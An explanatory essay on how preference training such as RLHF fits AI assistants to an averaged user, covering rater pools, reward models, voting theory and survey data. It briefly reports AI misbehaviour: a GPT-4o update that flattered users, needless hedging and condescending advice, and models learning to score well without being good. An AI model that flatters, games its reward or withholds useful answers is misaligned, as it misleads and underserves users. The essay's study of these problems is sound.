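# How Optimizing for an Average User Shapes AI Model Behavior

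## How an AI assistant is fitted to its users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers train it further by having people compare its answers and adjusting it toward the ones they choose. Most of these people are paid raters rather than the product's eventual users. There may be a few dozen or a few thousand of them, and their pooled choices shape what the assistant tells everyone else.

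Some researchers object that this procedure fits the assistant to an "average user", a single stand-in for a varied population, whether a mean, a median, a majority or a stereotype. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this stand-in "represents no real person particularly well" and that actual people get worse answers as a result. Whether that is right depends partly on what the raters see, how much information from their choices the training keeps, and where else in the process somebody has to imagine the user.

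### From predicting text to answering people

Suppose two people type the same request, "Explain how a mortgage works." One is nineteen and has never borrowed money. The other keeps the books for a small firm and wants to know why the early payments barely reduce the debt. Unless they add something about themselves or the assistant has a record of earlier conversations, the model receives the same input from both.

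An assistant's information about mortgages comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which the developer trains a model to continue passages from a very large collection of human writing. A model at this stage may treat a request as another passage to continue. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, a model of this kind, for a short story in French about a frog travelling through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments instead of a story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports this example and documents each later stage of training for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still describes the method used in those stages as the dominant way to bring a pretrained model into line with human goals.

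In the next stage, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. A contractor writing an example answer about mortgages must decide whether to define "interest" and whether to show the arithmetic of a payment schedule. OpenAI's researchers gave contractors written instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, but contractors could not ask the person who would read the answer. They had to guess who that reader was, and the model learned their guesses along with the format of the answers.

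For each of some 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between six and 36 winner-loser pairs. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the writer of the prompt had wanted and to skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear. Raters could not see the setting in which anyone would read the answer, so a rater looking at the mortgage request would not know about the bookkeeper.

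The raters' instructions fill some of that gap with assumptions about the user. For their final evaluations, the OpenAI researchers told raters to favor clear language, to credit an answer to the question the user meant to ask, and not to assume that "football" meant the American game. In borderline cases, raters had to pick the answer they would rather receive from a "customer assistant". For the mortgage request, that test probably favors a courteous explanation from first principles, since customer assistants deal with strangers and assume little about them. Instructions can also produce habits that no user requested. InstructGPT, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspected that they had encouraged such hedging by telling raters to reward humility about what one knows.

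Developers can't afford to have people judge every answer a model produces in training, so they train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. In InstructGPT's version, if two answers have equal scores, raters are predicted to split evenly between them. If one answer leads by one point, raters are predicted to choose it 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88 percent. Each answer gets the same score for all users, whether they are beginners or bookkeepers. If those two groups would rank a pair of mortgage explanations in opposite orders, one pair of scores has to cover both groups, and the conflict is resolved mathematically.

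In the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. OpenAI did this with about 31,000 further prompts. Because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters, an assistant trained this way for long enough learns to write text that scores well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, usually the one trained on example answers. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It compares how probable each fragment of text is under the assistant in training and under the starting model, and lowers the score for wording that has become much more likely. The more weight the developer gives the penalty,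 the closer the mortgage answer stays to what the contractors' examples taught, including their guess about the reader, and the less the reward model's score affects it.

The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is the best-known form of preference training, adjusting a model toward answers that people, or models imitating people, choose over others. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Coyne notes that nearly all the same questions about raters apply to it.

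Developers increasingly use another language model to judge answers. Coyne reports that in initial studies this kind of feedback did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. In one form, Constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles and a model applies them to pairs of answers. People still decide whom the answer is for, but they now do so when they write the grader's prompt. A prompt that asks which mortgage explanation a typical reader would find clearer explicitly makes the average user the standard, while one that asks which explanation is more complete would tend to favor the bookkeeper. The developer's general guidelines on conduct and tone can shape both the graders' prompts and the human raters' instructions. A line telling the assistant to assume the user has no financial background would largely determine the mortgage answer before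 any rater saw it.

At the end of development, a developer can give a new version of the assistant to a small share of actual users and compare thumbs-up ratings or how often people return. The bookkeeper's rating now counts, but a single figure for all users can hide it. If nine in ten people who ask about mortgages are beginners, a version written for beginners can raise the overall rating even if every bookkeeper rates it lower. The choice of measure also matters. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a business building on a model may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, while those people may not want to. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had looked good in live tests but turned out to flatter users.

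### The raters and the users

Developers typically hire raters as contractors through freelance marketplaces and data-labelling firms. Critics often describe these raters as Western, and Gârbacea writes that current datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western and educated people. InstructGPT's raters only partly fit that description. In a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and three quarters were under 35. The contractors worked almost entirely in English, and OpenAI had selected them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent agreement.

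Preference data comes from a small number of people. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) used a public dataset of summary comparisons in which 53 workers had labelled about 92,900 training examples, or about 1,750 each. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one of the larger recent efforts, which drew on 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 comparisons per person. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, so even a pool of 3,603 raters would have only one for every 333,000 of them.

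A few thousand well-chosen raters could measure quite accurately how many users want the short explanation and how many want the long one, just as pollsters estimate the opinions of whole countries from about a thousand respondents. The difficulty is in how developers choose the raters and what happens to the measurement afterwards. If users are split 60 to 40, an assistant with only the request to go on must still produce an answer, whereas pollsters can just report the split.

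Some evidence suggests that raters' tastes carry over to other people. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the raters predicted those of the remaining fifth 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the raters they were trained on. So the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 individuals. But the second group was hired through the same firms, and the tests don't show how well either group's preferences match those of a wider range of users.

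Raters also disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the common assumption is that all the choices reflect one fixed preference and that disagreement is noise. Some of it surely is, since people get tired and misread, but sometimes two careful raters want different things. The records seldom show which is the case, because they typically hold only the prompt, the answers and the choice, and because OpenAI, to save money, usually had only one rater judge each comparison.

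Raters may not all be answering the same question. Coyne contrasts the OpenAI project with work at Anthropic in the same year. The OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, while the Anthropic work let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. When instructions are vague, one rater may choose the mortgage explanation she prefers, another the one he thinks most people would prefer, and a third the one the company seems to want. The pooled result then mixes the raters' own tastes with their guesses about a typical user. The five-country project avoided some of this by telling participants to give their individual opinion, whereas such projects often supply an outside rubric.

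### Bland, alike, condescending

Complaints about assistants fitted to an average user tend to run together three faults that need different evidence.

A single answer is *bland* when it is cautious, neutral and conventional but a more distinct one would be more useful. For example, a couple tells an assistant their income, savings and plans to move within three years, and asks whether to take a fixed-rate or variable-rate mortgage. The assistant lists the merits of each and says the choice depends on their circumstances, even though they have already described them.

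*Homogenization* means that many answers or texts resemble one another across samples, models or writers. For example, twenty house-hunters might each ask for a letter to persuade a seller, and each get a warm, well-written one that opens with the light in the kitchen. The similarity becomes a problem for the buyers only when the same seller reads all twenty letters.

*Condescension* means explaining, warning, simplifying or withholding more than the person addressed needs. For example, a mortgage broker asks for the formula for a monthly repayment, and the assistant explains what interest is and recommends consulting a mortgage professional.

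These can occur separately. The twenty letters are not bland individually, and a lecture can be vivid and still condescending. *Flattening* is a convenient word for all three, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### The argument and its weak points

Gârbacea argues that users differ in what they need from an answer, that training reduces those differences to one signal, and that this makes answers bland, alike or condescending. Gârbacea concludes that people would be better served by assistants fitted to them in some other way. The conclusion depends on every step, and a person can accept the early ones and still reject it.

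Few people dispute that users differ. Gârbacea observes that the same explanation can suit one person perfectly and seem incomprehensible or condescending to another. It is less clear how often these differences matter and how often the request already reveals them. For example, someone who asks about amortization schedules probably already knows something about loans.

The claim about collapse concerns differences between users that the request does not reveal. Shashidhar and colleagues state the standard assumption that every rater has the same preference between any two responses to a prompt. *Hidden context* is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's age or profession, and a single score cannot vary with it. It is not yet settled what such a score favors when people disagree. Gârbacea sometimes describes a middle position that half-satisfies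 everyone and sometimes a majority taste that wins outright, which are different outcomes for the bookkeeper.

It is easier to show that an assistant's outputs have collapsed than to establish why. An assistant may hedge because its raters' tastes cancelled out, or because raters were told to reward hedging, as the OpenAI researchers suspected in the pumpkin case. Its letters may resemble one another because the pretraining text was full of such letters. It may explain interest to the mortgage broker because a guideline assumed the user was a novice. A better way of pooling raters' choices would be the obvious remedy only if the cause was that their tastes cancelled out.

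The last step in the argument depends on what preference training is compared with. Raters strongly favored it over no such training, preferring the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. Critics instead compare it with fitting an assistant to individuals or groups. Gârbacea favors this approach but grants that it brings risks of filter bubbles and psychological manipulation. Ouyang and colleagues had already written that no one could train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once. They suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but added that these models might still affect people outside the group that chose them.

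## What "average user" means and how few people match it

Whether anyone resembles the average user depends on the kind of average and on how many of a person's traits have to match it. The phrase has at least five meanings, which a small example can distinguish.

### Five kinds of average

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant how a mortgage works. Forty want an answer of about 50 words, 25 want 150 and 35 want 400, but the developer has to choose one length for everybody.

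The *mean* is the sum of the lengths people want divided by the number of people. Here it is 197.5 words, which nobody asked for. The mean minimizes the average squared miss. Squaring gives large misses far more weight than small ones, so people at the extremes affect the mean most. If the 35 who like long answers wanted 1,000 words instead of 400, the mean would more than double, to 407.5.

The *median* is the length the middle person wants when everyone is ordered by preferred length. Here it is 150 words, and it would stay there however much the 35 people at the long end wanted to read. It gives the smallest average miss when the misses aren't squared.

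The *most common type* of user, which statisticians call the mode, wants 50 words. Choosing that length gives 40 people exactly what they want and ignores what the other 60 want.

The *majority's choice* depends on which options are offered. If people vote between 50 and 150 words and each picks the option closer to the length they prefer, 150 wins by 60 to 40. It also beats 400, by 65 to 35. But if all three lengths are offered together, 50 words leads with 40 votes and no length has a majority. When preferences differ in only one quality, such as length, and people always pick the closer option, the median preference wins every two-way vote. When preferences differ in two or more qualities, there may be no option that wins every two-way vote.

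The *stereotype* is the person a rater or guideline writer imagines, perhaps a nervous first-time buyer who needs 300 words, and is not derived from the users themselves. It may happen to be close to one of the other four, but new data about users will change it only if somebody looks at the data and changes their mind.

Gârbacea's two versions of the average user match different entries on this list. In one diagram, users form separate clusters and the pooled reward model sits in the sparse space between them, where a mean can fall. In another example from the same paper, 60 percent of raters prefer directness, 40 percent prefer caveats, and training produces a direct assistant. That would be the majority's choice and would suit most people well.

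### When the middle suits nobody

The mean is a bad target in a simpler population where half the users want an answer length of 0.2 and half want 0.8, on a scale from 0 (the shortest answer anyone would want) to 1 (the longest). The mean is 0.5, which no user wants.

For an answer of length x, the average squared error is (x − 0.5)² + 0.09. This equals 0.09 at 0.5 and 0.18 at either 0.2 or 0.8, so an answer that nobody wanted has half the error of one that half the users would find perfect. If each user is satisfied only by an answer within 0.1 of their ideal, however, an answer at 0.2 satisfies half the users, while the middle answer satisfies none.

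The two verdicts differ because they rest on different assumptions about how fast satisfaction falls with distance from a user's ideal. If it falls in a straight line, every length from 0.2 to 0.8 does equally well on average, since whatever one group gains the other loses. A bell-shaped curve is perhaps more realistic, because small misses hardly matter, larger ones matter a lot, and beyond a certain point the answer is useless. One such curve gives satisfaction as exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance from the user's ideal and w measures tolerance, so satisfaction is 1 at the ideal. With a tolerance of 0.1, the middle answer gives an average satisfaction of 0.01 and an answer at 0.2 gives 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.4, the middle gives 0.75 and the answer at 0.2 gives 0.66. The middle becomes the best single answer once tolerance reaches 0.3, half the distance between the groups.

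A compromise therefore fails users only when their preferences are far apart relative to how much of a miss they will tolerate. That tolerance probably varies from one quality of a response to another. Someone who wanted 150 words may not mind reading 200, but someone who asks whether to fix their mortgage rate gets little from half a recommendation.

### The Air Force's average man

The best-known evidence that average people are rare comes from body measurements. In *The "Average Man"?*, a technical note from a US Air Force medical laboratory, Daniels (1952) searched a 1950 survey of the force's flying personnel for men who were average in several respects at once.

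Daniels began with the example of a doorway. If it were only as high as the average man, about 5 feet 9 inches, roughly half the men would have to stoop. A door for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95 percent through upright. Only a door that is too low causes trouble, so the best height is near the top of the range. The same can be true of explanations. A bookkeeper can skip a definition of interest but a beginner cannot supply a missing one, which is a reason to pitch a single answer toward beginners even if they are a minority of readers.

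Daniels then chose ten of more than 130 measurements and called a man "approximately average" on one of them if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) of the mean. This range includes roughly the middle 25 to 30 percent of men, and for most measurements it is at least as wide as a full clothing size. Daniels rounded the limits to whole centimeters, which widened some ranges, so 42 percent of men counted as having an average neck. He started with all 4,063 men, kept those of average height, then kept those who also had an average chest, and continued down the list.

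Seventy years later, *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the elimination on two newer surveys. ANSUR II covers US Army personnel, about a third of them women, and CAESAR covers civilians in North America and Europe. In the ANSUR II data, only 20 to 25 percent of people fell within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean on a typical measurement, so the researchers widened the band to 0.35.

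| Measurement, in order | Air Force men in the band, of 4,063 | Air Force men left | Men left if measurements were unrelated | ANSUR II: people left, of 6,068 | CAESAR: people left, of 2,391 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,605 | 585 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 | 492 | 192 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 | 271 | 104 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 | 161 | 61 |
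| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 | 91 | 42 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 | 37 | 16 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 | 13 | 5 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 | 9 | 1 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 | 3 | 0 |

The fourth column comes from multiplying the shares in the second. If the ten measurements were unrelated, a man's chance of passing all ten would be 0.26 × 0.25 × 0.31 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.42 × 0.24 × 0.27 × 0.25, or about one in 354,000. The expected number in a group of 4,063 would be 0.01 men. The last row is therefore empty mostly because multiplying ten such shares gives a tiny number, and any ten loosely related traits would produce a similar result.

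Body measurements are correlated, so a man who is average on some is more likely to be average on others. Only 31 percent of all the men had average sleeve lengths, but 47 percent of those with an average height and chest did. Two men were average on the first nine measurements, about 40 times as many as if the measurements had been unrelated. If all ten had been perfectly correlated, nearly a quarter of the men would have been average on every one, but the correlations in real bodies are much weaker. Daniels also checked one of the last two men on 100 further measurements and found 62 in the middle 40 percent of the population, 29 below it and nine above.

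The replication found only three average people, all of them men in ANSUR II. At that rate, 0.049 percent, Daniels would have expected two in his sample and would have found none about 13 percent of the time, so chance could explain the difference between his result and the replication's. The women in ANSUR II were eliminated faster, and none remained after the sixth measurement. A mean taken over both sexes lies between the men's and women's means, and is closer to the men's when men are the larger group. Pettys-Baker and colleagues also estimated that there are 387.1 million average people worldwide, but 0.049 percent of 7.9 billion is about 3.9 million.

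Daniels chose the ten measurements because they were useful for designing clothes, though he remarks in a parenthesis that measurements suited to cockpits would have given much the same result. He advised designing for a stated range of people instead of the average, and offered engineers custom calculations when several dimensions mattered at once. Pettys-Baker and colleagues repeat a popular version of this episode from Todd Rose's 2015 book *The End of Average*, in which Daniels was investigating plane crashes. In that version, cockpits built to the dimensions of pilots in 1926 had contributed to as many as 17 crashes in a day, and the Air Force wanted new measurements to redesign them. Daniels mentions no crashes in his note and reports no redesign.

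### How far the comparison with bodies goes

Gârbacea likens pooled training to making a single shoe size for all humans. The comparison works to the extent that answers, like clothes, have to fit in many respects at once. A flight suit that is too tight in one place is a bad flight suit, even if it fits everywhere else. But someone asking about mortgages may care about length and technical level and be indifferent to tone, format and the choice of examples. When only two traits matter, more people match the average, though still not many. After two of Daniels's measurements, 302 men, or 7 percent, remained.

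How many users an average answer satisfies depends on how much deviation they tolerate as well as how many qualities they care about. Suppose preferences for each quality follow a bell curve, are unrelated to one another, and users are content with anything within one standard deviation of their ideal. An answer aimed at the mean would then satisfy 68 percent of people on one quality, 47 percent on two and 2 percent on ten. If they tolerate two standard deviations, it would satisfy 63 percent even on ten. Daniels showed that few people are average, but something made for the average can still serve many people well if their tolerances are wider than his bands.

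Some qualities, such as accuracy, don't require a compromise between users, because nearly everyone wants an accurate answer and nobody loses when it becomes more accurate. Where preferences differ, as with length, users can ask for a shorter version, whereas clothing makers have to produce several sizes. But asking takes effort, and a user has to know that a better answer is available.

### What people want from AI answers

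Researchers can measure how much people differ about AI answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries, including samples intended to mirror the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. Each then had about six conversations with language models on topics they chose: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. For every opening message, they saw answers from up to four of 21 models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the ratings as numbers from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

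Participants in the survey by Kirk and colleagues broadly agreed about some qualities but not others. On average, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They rated the importance of an AI model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. If those ratings were normally distributed, only about 30 percent of participants would be within ten points of the mean. The average therefore describes most participants' views on accuracy fairly well, but not their views on whether a model should share their values.

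Ratings varied by group. Of the 21 models, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation could reflect what people in each place asked about. But the researchers also found clusters of nearly identical questions, and people still rated the answers differently. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked whether God exists.

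In the American sample, when the most popular model appeared beside three others, people chose it at most 45 percent of the time. That is almost twice the 25 percent expected by chance, so the models were not interchangeable, but most people still preferred one of the others. Averages could also hide worse results for some groups. Letting 100 white Americans choose the model was slightly better for the population as a whole than letting a representative sample of 100 Americans choose it, but worse for people who were not white.

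PRISM probably overstates disagreement in ordinary use, since two thirds of its conversations were by design about values or controversies. But it may understate disagreement about answer length, because it instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer.

The survey behind the Community Alignment dataset used everyday requests instead, such as travel tips, a wedding toast or advice on public speaking. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that researchers at Meta, working with the polling company YouGov, surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries where the dataset's raters lived. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and picked one of four answers to each. One answer was a Llama model's default, and the researchers had selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced. Most prompts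 used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores for each person. In all five countries, the averages formed a single hump centered near "balanced", with many people well to either side. The countries were similar, and most of the variation was within them. On these two scales, for everyday requests, people were most concentrated near the middle, whereas Gârbacea's diagram shows the middle as empty.

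That finding needs careful interpretation because averaging itself produces humps. A person who picks a traditional answer to one prompt and a secular one to the next gets the same 0.5 as a person who picks the balanced answer both times. Each score also reflects few choices. The main analysis excludes every choice of the default, which Americans picked 61 percent of the time. If that rate held throughout, an American's position on each scale is based on about three choices. Someone choosing at random among three options would miss the exact middle 74 percent of the time after three choices, so some of the spread to either side must be due to chance.

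The omitted choices, those for the default answer, made up 61 percent of choices in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. Choosing at random among the four options would give 25 percent. In three countries, most choices went to an answer written for nobody in particular over alternatives designed to appeal to different values, but in India nearly two thirds went to the alternatives. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the default usually leaned toward self-expression or secular-rational values, so people with those leanings often had two suitable options.

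### How much of the disagreement is noise

These figures would mean less if people changed their minds from day to day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called an answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

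Suppose each rater has a settled preference but records the opposite with probability e. The same rater's judgments in two sessions then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 68 percent agreement means that e is 0.2, or one error in five. Two different raters with identical tastes would also agree only 68 percent of the time. The 73 percent agreement among OpenAI's contractors is therefore no evidence by itself that their tastes differed. However, the 68 percent figure is a rough estimate based on ten people and 75 pairs, and the InstructGPT comparisons may have been easier.

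Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make the broadest case that ratings are noisy. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and in 136 of them (20 percent) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

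Ghafouri and colleagues sort such cases using ideas from survey research. In a *non-attitude*, the person has no opinion but answers because someone asked. In a *constructed preference*, the person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Among 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly repeated exchanges, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares apply only to inconsistent ratings. A slider is also a stricter test of consistency than a choice, because someone can move two answers from 80 to 60 and still prefer the same one. Preference training mostly uses which answer the person preferred.

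The noise also doesn't necessarily cancel out in a large pool of raters. In a second dataset, where people judged how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

Other researchers think disagreement is mostly real. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Setting aside pairs on which everyone was undecided or leaned only slightly, the researchers found opposed preferences on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They then labeled the likely causes in samples of these pairs, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref disagreements and 44 percent of those in HelpSteer2, and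 an unclear request in about a fifth of each. Factual or other errors played a part in 14 and 24 percent. How much expertise an answer assumes, which is the difference between the beginner and the bookkeeper, played a part in 10 percent of both.

These causes are plausible, but the researchers inferred them; the raters did not explain their choices. Raters might disagree about a 356-word answer and a 53-word one because they have lasting preferences about length, or because some were in a hurry that day. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead treats disagreement in the same MultiPref data as a sign of unreliable raters, and gives them an average reliability score of 0.646. But a score estimated from the choices themselves can be low for a careful rater with unusual tastes.

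*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the longest follow-up so far, suggests that people's general wishes for how an AI should behave are steadier than their judgments of particular conversations. The study brought back 530 PRISM participants after nearly two years. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But when the same people rated and ranked four conversations in one sitting, their top-rated and top-ranked models matched only 68.8 percent of the time.

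Kirk and colleagues also compared a model tuned to each participant's past ratings with one tuned to everyone's pooled ratings. Participants picked the individually tuned model's opening answer 31.8 percent of the time and the pooled model's 28.5 percent, with two other models sharing the rest. The gap could be small because people's stable tastes overlap a good deal, or because PRISM had too little data on each person, since the typical participant had supplied only 19 comparisons.

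No consistency check would reveal that raters are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. A developer would then do better to rewrite the instructions than to build a separate assistant for each rater. If raters make random mistakes, the developer needs more raters on each comparison. Only lasting differences in taste are a reason to doubt that their ratings should be pooled.

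To separate slips from differences in taste, researchers would need many people to judge the same pairs twice, some weeks apart. If raters agreed with themselves 68 percent of the time and with one another 60 percent of the time, the simple model above would imply that they truly differed on about 22 percent of pairs, even though their recorded choices differed on 40 percent. The Community Alignment dataset meets part of this need, with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice.

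## What training on pooled preferences computes

Raters disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they have different tastes. Training has to turn both kinds of disagreement into one score per answer. The top-scoring answer can be a compromise, a majority's favorite or the most useful answer on average, depending on who disagrees about what.

### From choices to scores

The usual formula bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that a rater chooses a is

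exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

In the preference model used for InstructGPT, the predicted probability that a rater chooses response a over response b depends only on the gap between their scores. If a leads by one point, the probability is 73 percent. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If a share p of raters chooses a over b, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). A 60/40 split gives a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points, and an 80/20 split gives ln 4, or about 1.39.

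Bradley and Terry's formula describes a single rater who picks option a six times in ten. A population in which 60 people always pick a and 40 never do produces the same score gap, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether individual raters are hesitant or consistently disagree with each other.

With three or more answers, there may be no set of scores that fits the votes. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a brief explanation to a middling one, 60 percent prefer the middling one to a detailed one, and 60 percent prefer the detailed one to the brief one. Such a cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent. Scores can't represent it because they can only rank answers from lowest to highest. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which doesn't reflect the 60 percent majorities.

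### Why the scores follow a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters differ in ways that the reward model has no information about, the fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count*, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

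The proof relies on each answer's predicted average win rate equaling its actual one when the reward model fits the data best. If the model predicted too low a win rate for an answer, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same field, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the match between predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating tournament players.

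The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any pair of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly.

The win rate that counts depends on which answers the developer included and how often each one appears. If a model writes ten paraphrases of the same short explanation, beating that explanation counts ten times. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) estimated group preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of comparisons could change the Borda ranking of the options in 306 of those questions, and the top option in 136.

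Reward models also can't score each answer separately, because they have to generalize to answers no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues describe how a reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, so the best overall fit may misorder a pair that has little influence on the total. Pooled training therefore approximates Borda count under good conditions, but under poor conditions it can produce a worse result than any sensible voting rule would.

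### When the vote and the average disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users come from high-income families and lose one unit of usefulness by reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20 percent gain ten units. Users vote 80 to 20 against the information, so the information scores 1.39 points lower than other content. But its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so it would be better to include it.

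More votes would not help, because a choice records which option a person prefers but not how much difference it makes to them. If the low-income students gained only two units instead of ten, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the grant out would be right, yet every user would vote as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such choices, however many, can always rank answers by average usefulness.

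Pooling is safest when disagreement among raters is random. The same researchers show that pooled scores rank answers by average usefulness if raters' differences from the average are independent from one answer to the next and equally spread out for every answer. Random slips in judgment could meet both conditions. The Pell Grant example badly violates the equal-spread condition, because the information is worth 8.8 units more than average to some students and 2.2 less to the rest, while opinions of the alternative hardly vary. A lasting taste for detail violates independence, because a rater who likes one detailed answer more than most people do will probably like the next one more as well.

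The answer that most users prefer can also lose. In another example from the paper, adapted here to mortgage answers, 60 percent of users get ten units of value from a worked calculation, three from an overview and two from a list of links. Another 30 percent get zero, three and two units from these answers, in the same order, and the last 10 percent get zero, one and two. The calculation has the highest average value, at 6 units against 2.8 for the overview, and 60 percent of users prefer it to each alternative. But 90 percent prefer the overview to the links, which raises the overview's Borda count to 0.65, above the calculation's 0.60. Without the links in the comparisons, the calculation would have won.

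This example also shows why raters might misreport their preferences. If a sixth of those who favor the calculation claimed to prefer the links to the overview, the overview's count would fall to 0.60, tying it with the calculation. If any more did so, the calculation would come out ahead. Contractors who will never use the product have little reason to misreport, but customers rating their own assistant might have one.

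Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling with a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had compared answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the standard could not be inferred from the prompt. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful content. The model trained only on helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher in 52 percent of pairs, and the model trained only on harmlessness choices did so in 4 percent. The model trained on the combined data did so in 25 percent, a rate that fits neither standard.

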